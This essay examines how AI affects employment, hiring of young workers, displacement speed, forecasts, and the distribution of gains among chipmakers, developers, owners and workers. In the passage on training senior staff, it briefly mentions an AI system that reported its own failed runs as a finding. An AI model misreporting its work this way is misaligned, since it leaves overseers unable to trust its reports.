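One useful benchmark is full conversion, the case in which all the time workers save by using AI turns into lower employment. This need not happen, but if it did, employment would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of work time that people spend using AI, since workers report saving about 0.36 hours per hour of use.

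Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in occupations more exposed to AI rose about 1.3% relative to less exposed ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from −5.0% to +7.6%, so the data are also consistent with a relative loss of up to 5%.

To compare the two, Meng and Chen need to know how much more the exposed occupations use AI. They assume that hours of use rise in proportion to exposure, which gives a difference of very roughly 13 percentage points of work time. Their upper bound is a 5% employment loss spread over those 13 points, or about 0.39% per point. Full conversion, at 0.36% per point, would have cut employment in the exposed occupations by about 4.6%. That is just inside the interval, so they can't rule it out. In the other comparison, which follows a design by Bharat Chandar, the upper bound is 0.45% per point and the benchmark is 0.35%.

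The 0.39 is a worst case, not an estimate of jobs lost. It is so close to 0.36 that small choices in the analysis can change the conclusion. When Meng and Chen removed an earlier trend from the data, full conversion at first seemed to be ruled out, but that result disappeared once they ran many more simulations. The proportionality assumption matters more. Across 22 broad occupation groups, hours of AI use rise only about a quarter as steeply with exposure as they assume. If the same is true of individual occupations, full conversion would have had a much smaller effect on employment, and these comparisons would have been even less likely to detect it.

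Low statistical power also helps to reconcile the Yale and ADP findings. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. If their share is similar in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall among them would be less than 2% of all staff there, which is too small to detect with an interval of −5.0% to +7.6%. Entry-level hiring may therefore have fallen even if the finding of no overall effect is correct.

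The Danish study has more statistical power. Meng and Chen calculate from its figures that job losses could equal at most about a third of the time saved, if all the losses fell on early-career workers. The calculation assumes, among other things, that people who use AI because their employers encouraged it save as much time as other users. Even with these assumptions, the Danish finding is considerably more informative than the American ones.

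### What else could have slowed hiring

Interest rates are the most obvious rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages expansion. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation of the entry-level decline flawed, and suggested that Brynjolfsson and colleagues test for the effect of interest rates. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates left the 18-point gap almost unchanged. Work can be very sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI, as in construction. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Tucker, using a different method, attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment to monetary policy, but finds that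 monetary policy can't explain the sudden fall in hires.

Over-hiring during the pandemic probably matters most in technology, where many software companies expanded quickly in 2020 and 2021 and then had more staff than they needed. But the gap in the ADP data persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms, and also when they exclude computer occupations. This weakens the over-hiring explanation, though other industries that hire office workers may have over-expanded too.

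Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. New hires learn less when their colleagues are at home, which could make firms reluctant to take on beginners, and jobs that people can do from home also tend to be exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and job adverts, and find that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP data and still found a link. The two results may differ because of the data, and nobody has yet settled which source is more reliable here. Fairlie and Wu find some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 is related to how easily people can do an occupation remotely.

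Young people also suffer more than others whenever employers stop hiring, because most of them have no job to keep. Economists describe the current US market as "low-hire, low-fire". Research by Rodgers and Kassens, reported by CIO Dive, links roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, so on that estimate most of the rise has other causes. Meng and Chen found in earlier work that young workers in the occupations now exposed to AI also lost ground around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. The advantage young graduates once had in finding work quickly has been shrinking since about 2000, according to earlier research by Kaymak described in Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*.

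None of these other explanations accounts for all of the evidence. Interest rates could explain when hiring slowed, but not why it kept falling after rates peaked. A general hiring slump doesn't explain why young people did worse in jobs where users hand tasks to AI. But AI doesn't explain everything either, given the earlier trends and the evidence from Danish workplaces. AI has probably contributed to slower entry-level hiring in the US, but current data aren't enough to measure how much.

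### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Counts of the layoffs that companies blame on AI are unreliable, because employers have reasons to misstate the cause and outsiders usually can't check. A company that hired too many people can present the cuts as a sign of technical progress, which sounds better to investors than admitting a mistake. Critics call this "AI washing". Other companies may prefer not to mention AI because replacing people with software is unpopular.

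It is hard to tell whether AI caused Amazon's job cuts. In January 2026 the company announced 16,000 cuts, bringing the total since October 2025 to more than 30,000. It was also investing heavily in AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the cuts also cites a Yale Budget Lab report that calls fears about AI's current effect on jobs "largely speculative". The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, goes further and calls AI a scapegoat for downsizing. He argues that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, which gives him an interest in this view, but his point about timing is reasonable for layoffs in 2023 and 2024.

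Layoff records are more reliable than press releases. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) reports that the Yale researchers found no meaningful relationship between an industry's AI exposure and its layoffs through August 2025. But a study of California unemployment insurance claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

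In a YouGov survey of 1,250 Americans in July and August 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The 3% amounts to fewer than 40 respondents, and few of them can have known for certain why their employer let them go. The question also leaves out graduates who were never hired, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest, because they had no job to lose.

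## How fast could displacement come, and why does speed matter?

The same number of lost jobs does more harm if they all go within a few years, because the people who held them then compete for the same vacancies. The unemployment rate depends on two monthly flows, the share of workers who lose their jobs (s) and the share of unemployed people who find one (f). If both stay constant, unemployment settles where as many people enter it as leave it:

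u = s / (s + f)

If s is 1% and f is 24%, the unemployment rate is 1/25, or 4.0%. These round numbers are close to the American ones. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a normal US labour market with a monthly s of about 0.92%, a monthly f of about 23%, and 3.8% unemployment.

Now suppose that AI displaces 9% of workers, on top of the people who lose their jobs anyway.

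| Case | s | f | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement by AI | 1% | 24% | 4.0% |
| 9% displaced evenly over ten years | 1.075% | 24% | 4.3% |
| 9% displaced evenly over two years | 1.375% | 24% | 5.4% |
| 9% displaced over two years, and job finding halves | 1.375% | 12% | 10.3% |

This calculation shows that slower job finding can raise unemployment more than faster job loss. Halving the job-finding rate, f, would raise unemployment to 7.7% even if AI displaced nobody. These figures are illustrative and not a forecast.

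Rapid displacement would probably also reduce f. If thousands of bookkeepers lose their jobs in the same year, few of them can become nurses or electricians in time to avoid a long search. Korinek and colleagues divide occupations into cognitive ones (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others, and find that only about one in seven unemployed people who get a job moves from one group to the other. Among former managers and professionals, only 10% leave cognitive work. If the same job losses were spread over ten years, many of the bookkeepers would retire anyway and fewer students would train as bookkeepers.

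Governments also need time to respond. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) points out that many US states run unemployment insurance on outdated computer systems and took months to set up emergency extensions during the pandemic. A household with two months of savings could run out of money before that help arrived.

### What displaced workers lose

Displaced workers can earn less even after they find new work, and the unemployment rate doesn't show this loss. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left distressed firms. Their long-term earnings losses averaged 25% a year. Their earnings started to fall before they left, and the losses were large even for those who found jobs at similar firms. The losses differed little by age or sex and depended more on the local job market and the worker's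 former industry.

Laid-off workers lose about twice as much in earnings when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to calculate men's lost earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounting later losses at 5% a year. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6% lost 1.4 years of their previous earnings, compared with 2.8 years when it was above 8%. A man who had earned $50,000 a year would lose $70,000 in the first case and $140,000 in the second. Huckfeldt (2022), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, explains this partly by hiring standards. Employers in skilled occupations raise them during recessions, so more displaced workers end up in less skilled jobs.

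People displaced by AI might do better than these workers, since a prosperous company can automate while other employers are still hiring. But they might also do worse. The Pennsylvanians who moved to similar firms could still use some of their skills, whereas an insurance clerk displaced by AI may find that other insurers are automating the same work.

Whole towns can also fail to recover. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, studied US local labour markets that lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports. The surge in imports levelled off in 2010, but by 2019 the share of people in work had still not recovered in the areas that faced the most competition. Most of the people who were no longer working in factories were not working elsewhere either. Bertrand (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, notes that workers mostly didn't move to places with more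 jobs, though economists had expected them to. Even on generous estimates of what shoppers gained from cheaper goods, Autor and colleagues find that average real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of areas. Job loss also led to fewer marriages, more child poverty and more deaths from drugs and alcohol.

AI might harm individual towns less, because office work is spread across many cities and few places depend on one kind of office work, though those with big call centres are an exception. But if AI displaced office workers everywhere at once, moving would help them less than it could have helped a laid-off furniture maker in 2005.

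A fast change could also leave firms short of experienced staff years later. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reports a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI threatens graduates' career paths. Employers depend on those paths too. If it takes eight years to train a senior auditor, a firm that hires no juniors from 2026 to 2029 will have no new senior auditors of its own from 2034 to 2037. It could hire them from rivals, but not if the rivals had all stopped hiring juniors too. The gap would matter most if AI still needed expert supervision, as it did when GPT-6 Astra reported its own failed runs as a finding. If AI can do the senior work by then, the firm won't need the auditors, but the people who never got a start will still have lost out. AI might also shorten the training, since in the call-centre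 study it helped novices much more than experienced agents.

### What forecasters expect

Goldman Sachs expects substantial displacement, but most of it not until a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of US workers, with slower hiring cutting employment by another 3%. In June, Briggs had described the 9% as about 15 million people over a decade. The estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%.

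Briggs bases the timing on what happened to routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. Their share of employment was stable while the economy grew, then fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Firms have a reason to cut these jobs in recessions, because a manager who puts off an unpopular reorganisation in good years may have no choice once sales fall.

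Four recessions with quite different causes are a small sample, but if the pattern held, AI would displace people when jobs are hardest to find, as in the last row of the table, and when losing a job reduces their pay the most. The 9% figure is also rough. In August 2025 Briggs and a colleague estimated 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%, using the same productivity assumption.

Goldman expects AI displacement to start having a larger effect only after 2027. For 2027 itself, it predicts 2.4% economic growth, no recession and another year in which employers hire and fire few people, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

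Amodei has forecast much faster displacement. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪* (2026), he argued in a June 2026 essay that lasting job loss may be inherent in a technology that reproduces human thinking on a large scale, so it could happen despite efforts to prevent it. Earlier machines, he said, left people's cognitive abilities in demand, so displaced workers could usually find other work.

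Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, a year and a half into Amodei's forecast period, which ends in May 2030. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). McCrory was describing current conditions, so his view is compatible with Amodei's forecast.

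Amodei has also argued, more hopefully, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. That would keep everyone employed only if customers bought ten times as much of what the workers produce. Demand for cotton cloth grew more than tenfold, but it took most of a century.

Korinek, McCrory and colleagues worked out what would have to happen for unemployment to rise that far, in a paper published by Anthropic's research institute. In their three scenarios for 2030, to which they attach no probabilities, unemployment reaches 3.9% (modest), 4.6% (substantial) and 11.9% (extreme). Only the extreme scenario falls within Amodei's range, near the bottom. It requires AI to perform almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, 90% of it without a worker, and to create no new tasks for people. Economic output would be growing by 15% a year. Among cognitive workers, 17.9% would be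 unemployed, while pay in all other occupations would be a third higher than without AI.

These figures could be too low even if the assumptions behind them are right, because the model leaves out recessions, the further job losses caused when displaced workers cut their spending, and the pay that people lose when they start again in a new occupation. On the other hand, the extreme scenario assumes that very few displaced cognitive workers can find other kinds of work, and nobody can measure that in advance.

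Many labour economists expect a slower change. One of them, Guy Berger, writes in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* that it will take "years and probably decades". He imagines a long series of transitions in different occupations, some fast, but not all at once. He is reasonably confident that AI won't cause mass unemployment that is as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and lasts longer, though he expects falling wages and costly moves for many of the workers affected.

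Berger argues that forecasts of rapid growth with mass unemployment rarely explain who will buy the extra output. He also notes that AI has barely touched large parts of the economy, and that software developers' share of US employment rose over the past year even though AI has changed their work more than most. That rise is good evidence that heavy AI use doesn't immediately destroy an occupation. His point about demand is less convincing if AI can do whole jobs, because machines could then produce the output and owners of capital could buy much of it.

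Berger and Briggs disagree more about whether workers will lose their jobs at different times than about how many will be affected. If occupations lose jobs in different years, displaced workers can move to other occupations. A recession would remove much of that protection, and Berger, too, expects recessions to remain the main cause of high unemployment.

### Faster AI progress and slow adoption

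AI's abilities may be improving faster than when some of these forecasters formed their views. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speedup within the next year. If progress stayed twice as fast, abilities that once seemed four years away would arrive in two.

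The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which most jobs don't have. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. Even if it arrived that soon, employers would still have to put it to use.

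Korinek and colleagues calculate the share of all work that involves AI by multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the share of that work for which people use it. They set these at 14% and 10% for mid-2026, so AI is involved in about 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, they reach 50% and 60% by the start of 2030, which brings AI's involvement to 30% of all work, a roughly twentyfold rise in three and a half years. If AI affected half of all tasks but people used it for only 20% of that work, it would be involved in 10% of all work, slightly less than in the substantial scenario.

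Past technologies usually spread much more slowly than the extreme scenario requires, and AI faces further obstacles in office work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Lichtenberg quotes, compares a job to a sandwich in which the filling (the central tasks) shrinks as AI does more of it, while the bun (specifying, supervising and checking the work) grows. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output. They like having people to supervise, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong and feel bad about firing people.

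Such habits could delay displacement for years, but some would not survive a recession. A manager who keeps a loyal assistant while profits are high may not be able to afford the salary when the company is losing money. Checking is likely to last longer, because a mistake costs just as much in a bad year.

### Displacement without layoffs

Managers' reluctance to fire people doesn't protect job applicants. US employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026, equal to 3.4% of all jobs, and laid off 1.6 million people. If people kept leaving their jobs at the usual rate, employers could shrink the workforce by 9% over two years by making about 11% fewer hires, without any extra layoffs. To make the same cut over ten years, they would need to make only about 2% fewer hires.

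*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for the same openings as people. Each firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant, and dismisses a person only if using AI would save enough to cover the cost of firing them. When AI costs 70% as much as a worker, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points, and layoffs account for more of the lost jobs than reduced hiring does. When AI costs the same as a worker, firms dismiss nobody, but unemployment rises by 9.2 points.

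Cheap AI does less harm here than AI that costs as much as a worker, because it encourages firms to expand and some of the new jobs go to people. When the costs are equal, firms grow less, but AI still fills many of the openings created when people leave their jobs, because it applies every month while an unemployed person may not hear of the vacancy. When demand is very sensitive to price, firms grow so much that unemployment barely rises, as in Bessen's account of the early cotton industry.

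The size of these effects means little for real economies. Wages in the simulation never adjust, and about 32% of people are unemployed after AI arrives, even when AI costs 70% as much as a worker. The result at equal cost also depends on an unlimited supply of AI applicants, but real employers often wouldn't bother switching to AI if it saved them nothing. The mechanism is still plausible, and it fits the 19% gap for young workers in the ADP data, which came from slower hiring. Most of this kind of displacement wouldn't show up in new claims for unemployment benefits, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim. In early November 2026, the four-week average of new claims was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record.

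## Who receives the gains?

When a company replaces a worker with software, the wage it stops paying becomes a gain for somebody else. Suppose an insurer spends $10 in wages on each claim and switches to an AI system that costs $4 per claim. The AI developer pays $3 of that to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends $2 on chips that cost 50 cents to make. If nobody has other costs, the insurer has $6 per claim to keep or pass on, the developer keeps $1, the cloud company $1 and the chipmaker $1.50.

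The split depends mostly on who faces competition. If rival insurers can buy the same system, they will undercut each other until premiums fall by about $6 per claim and customers receive the whole saving. The insurer's owners keep the saving if rivals can't adopt a similar system or customers rarely switch, and even in a competitive market they keep it until rivals catch up. The remaining claims staff can win part of it as higher pay if they are hard to replace or have a strong union. Some take it as free time by finishing a five-hour job in four hours without telling their employer.

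A developer whose model is the only one that handles claims well could charge nearly $10 instead of $4, which would leave the insurer with almost none of the gain. If three models do the job equally well, the price falls towards the cost of running them. Chipmakers and cloud companies gain most when every developer needs computing power at once and nobody can quickly build more.

Lower prices spread the gains most widely. Even a displaced claims clerk benefits from cheaper insurance, but saving a few dollars on the premium doesn't make up for losing a $40,000 salary.

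### Profits along the AI supply chain

In late 2026 the leading chip supplier is making far more profit than the AI developers.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67 cents |
| Anthropic, quarter to 30 September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3 cents |
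| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | −$1.60 |

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter, about twice that of a year earlier. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, more than Anthropic's revenue. The OpenAI figures come from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

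A shortage of computing power moves money from developers to suppliers, as Anthropic's results show. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third, although revenue rose by nearly half. It attributed the loss to two expenses, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than capacity it books years ahead, and took a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Its operating margin was 15% before donations and stock-based pay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

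The big cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). They collect money from AI at several points, including by renting computing power to developers. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, even though Google sells a competing model. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on the direct costs of its sales in 2025.

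These profits reflect a shortage that could end. Nvidia expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) to slip from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter, which is still very high.

Developers are telling investors that their own share of the gains will grow. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic values the work that knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025 at "more than $40 trillion". Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, quotes this figure and thinks the true one is below $20 trillion. All US wages come to roughly $12 trillion. If knowledge workers earn two-thirds of that, and the US does 43% of such work, the world total is about $18.6 trillion. This estimate is rough and counts only pay, although a worker's output is usually worth more than the wage.

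The filing presents the $40 trillion as value that AI could expand and does not claim that Anthropic will take over the wages. The investor Alex Brunicki was blunter about an earlier $30 trillion estimate, saying in Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) that when AI does a job from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

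Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, or 0.17% of $40 trillion. Bernstein and Cummings (2026) calculate in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* that the company would need more than $500 billion a year by 2031 to justify a $2 trillion valuation. If customers paid Anthropic a third of the wages they saved, $500 billion in revenue would mean $1.5 trillion in lost wages, about 8% of Scherer's total. But customers could also pay for work that nobody would otherwise have done, and then the same revenue would mean far fewer displaced workers.

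### Will a few firms take the whole market?

A market tips when being ahead helps firms get further ahead, until one or two hold nearly all of the market, as happened with internet search. AI could tip because training a leading model requires a huge upfront investment, which keeps small firms out. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research could also extend its lead with every model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this research advantage as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails.

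The evidence so far fits competition among a few rich companies better than a market coming under the control of one. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. However, the amount is only about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, and new models may be cheaper partly because they cost less to run.

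Anthropic's lead is also insecure. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI but warned that this might not last, with Google planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic then lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter. But customers have not left in large numbers. Those who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, which could mean that they are becoming dependent on it or just that they are finding more uses for AI.

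Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, limit what anyone can charge for similar work. Any company with suitable hardware can run one, so a developer that charges far more than the computing cost will lose customers who don't need the best model. This protects buyers of routine work, such as claims processing, from high prices more than it protects buyers whose work only a leading model can do.

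Open-weight models don't limit the price of chips, because whoever runs them still needs hardware. Cheap models may even raise demand for it. Nvidia has agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, so it could profit from both the chips and the site where people find models to run on them. The tendency towards concentration is therefore much clearer in chips than in models.

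Heavy spending by AI developers is evidence both for and against the view that they will keep most of the gains. Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing power and infrastructure, total about $895.4 billion, so much of what customers pay will go to suppliers. But very few companies could commit that much, and if the weaker developers ran out of money, the survivors could raise their prices.

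### Who controls an AI company

Shareholders can receive most of a company's profits and still have little control over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one example. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Neither the Class F share nor the trust's shares carry any right to profits.

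The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Together, these shares have less than half the votes, and their holders can't vote on the trust's board seats. Ordinary shareholders can therefore benefit if the company prospers, but they can't force it to raise prices, pay a dividend or release a model sooner.

The trust is meant to make Anthropic balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust has final control. He thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Whether this is safer than shareholder control depends on how much one trusts the seven founders, since customers and displaced workers have no vote under either arrangement.

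### Labour's share and who owns the rest

Workers' share of US income is at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it was 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6%. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of domestic income.

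After inflation, hourly compensation rose 0.7% over the year while output per hour rose 2.4%, so workers gained less than owners did. The data don't show how much AI contributed to this gap, and workers' share of income had been falling slowly since about 2000.

AI can also lower labour's share of income by raising profits, without displacing anyone. Nvidia's quarterly operating profit rose by $41.5 billion in a year, equal to about half a percent of US income, which is roughly $8 trillion a quarter. If the whole increase counted as US income and nothing else changed, labour's share would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point. A record-low labour share is therefore weak evidence that software is replacing people.

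A falling labour share would matter less for household security if everyone owned part of the companies that gain. But 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published in late 2025 by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The Gini coefficient measures concentration on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the essay's figures, it is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house is unlikely to gain much value from automation.

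Trammell and Patel also worried that ordinary savers couldn't invest in the fastest-growing AI companies, such as xAI, because they were private. xAI's owner, SpaceX, has since gone public, in June 2026, and raised $75 billion. Anthropic followed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News reports in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Those shares were worth at most $16 billion, or about 1% of the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion valuation the company hoped for. These investors can buy more on the stock exchange, but the gains from the company's early growth went to founders, employees and private investors.

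### Smaller pay gaps, larger wealth gaps

AI could make pay more equal while making wealth less equal. A lawyer who earns $200,000 makes five times as much as a care worker who earns $40,000. If AI takes over much of the legal work and the lawyer's pay falls to $120,000, the lawyer makes only three times as much. But if the law firm's owners keep the $80,000 saved, it goes to people who were probably already richer than the lawyer.

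Earlier automation was more likely than generative AI to widen both the gap between owners of capital and workers and the gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue in *Uneven Growth* (2021) that new technologies benefit owners of capital as well as highly skilled workers. Generative AI might not benefit skilled workers in the same way, because many of the occupations most exposed to it are well paid. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, office workers lose out and pay in other occupations rises.

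The pay gap might not narrow, though. Displaced lawyers may compete for less skilled jobs and push down pay there. The slowdown in entry-level hiring also hurts beginners more than their well-paid senior colleagues, which widens the gap within an occupation. Wage statistics alone could therefore misrepresent who is gaining from AI, in either direction.

### Would full automation concentrate wealth without limit?

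Trammell and Patel think it would, unless governments tax capital heavily and progressively across the world. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when people and machines needed each other. A workshop with ten carpenters gains a lot from its tenth hammer and very little from its thirtieth. So as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less, while better-equipped workers became more valuable and earned more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this view for the US.

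Full automation would remove the correction. If hammers could swing themselves, owners could keep adding them without needing carpenters, and the thirtieth would be as useful as the tenth. Nearly all income would then go to capital, so income would become at least as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

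Wealth inequality could keep rising if some families earn higher returns than others. If two families begin with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, one at 10% a year and the other at 8%, the first will be about six times as rich after a century and nearly forty times as rich after two. Today a poor person can overtake an heir by founding a successful company, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI does the founder's work too.

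Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, challenges an essay's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy. He says the essay treats several separate questions as one, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and whether returns differ between investors. Wear matters because owners have to spend part of their income on replacements. If machines bring in $100 a year and $60 of that is needed to replace them as they wear out, their owner is only $40 better off.

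Even automating every task may not send all income to owners. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) studies an economy that approaches full automation and derives a condition that determines whether owners receive all income. People might also keep paying for human services, as Imas expects, which would leave workers with a share.

For inequality to keep growing forever, some families would also have to keep saving or earning more than others for generations, without heirs who squander the money or divide it among many children. Trammell and Patel expect trusts to prevent much of the squandering, but they accept that AI might help small savers pool their money and earn returns closer to those of the rich. Their argument that inequality would jump after full automation is strong, but their argument that it would then grow forever is more speculative.

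The analyst Ben Thompson asks whether such inequality would matter if robots produced everything people wanted, according to TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026). For economic security, that depends on what people without capital can still afford. If wages hold up, as in Restrepo's model, a family without shares could live as well as before, even with neighbours thousands of times richer. But the family might lose its home if wages collapse, as they do in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

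## Why might firms automate more than is good for them together?

When a company replaces its phone agents with software, the agents spend less at other businesses. If those businesses are automating too, each loses sales because of the others' layoffs, and together they may automate past the point where their combined profit is highest.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how firms can automate more than is good for them together. In the model, automation hurts owners as well as workers, whereas most worries about automation are that owners will gain at workers' expense. The owners automate even though they know exactly what will happen.

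### How the trap works

A sector has N identical firms, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate. A person costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Income replacement, the share of lost pay that a displaced worker recovers, is η. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore costs the sector this much in sales:

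ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share the sector's sales equally, so the one that automates the task loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest.

Firms also face a friction, k, because some tasks are harder to hand over to AI than others. They start with the easiest, and once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, the next one costs kα to integrate. The firm stops when the saving no longer covers the costs it bears itself, which happens when s = ℓ/N + kα. Solving for α gives

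share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales, and would stop earlier:

share that maximises joint profit = (s − ℓ)/k

In one of the paper's illustrations, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay. With w = 1 and k = 1, the saving s is 0.70 and the lost demand ℓ is 0.35. If there are seven firms, each considers only its own share of that loss, 0.05, and automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for them as a group.

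Compared with no automation, each firm gains about 6.1% of its original wage bill at 35% automation but only 1.6% at 65%. For a firm with a $10 million wage bill, those gains are $612,500 and $162,500. The same formulas show why no firm holds back on its own.

| Gain for one firm with a $10 million wage bill | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| It automates 35% | $612,500 | −$287,500 |
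| It automates 65% | $1,062,500 | $162,500 |

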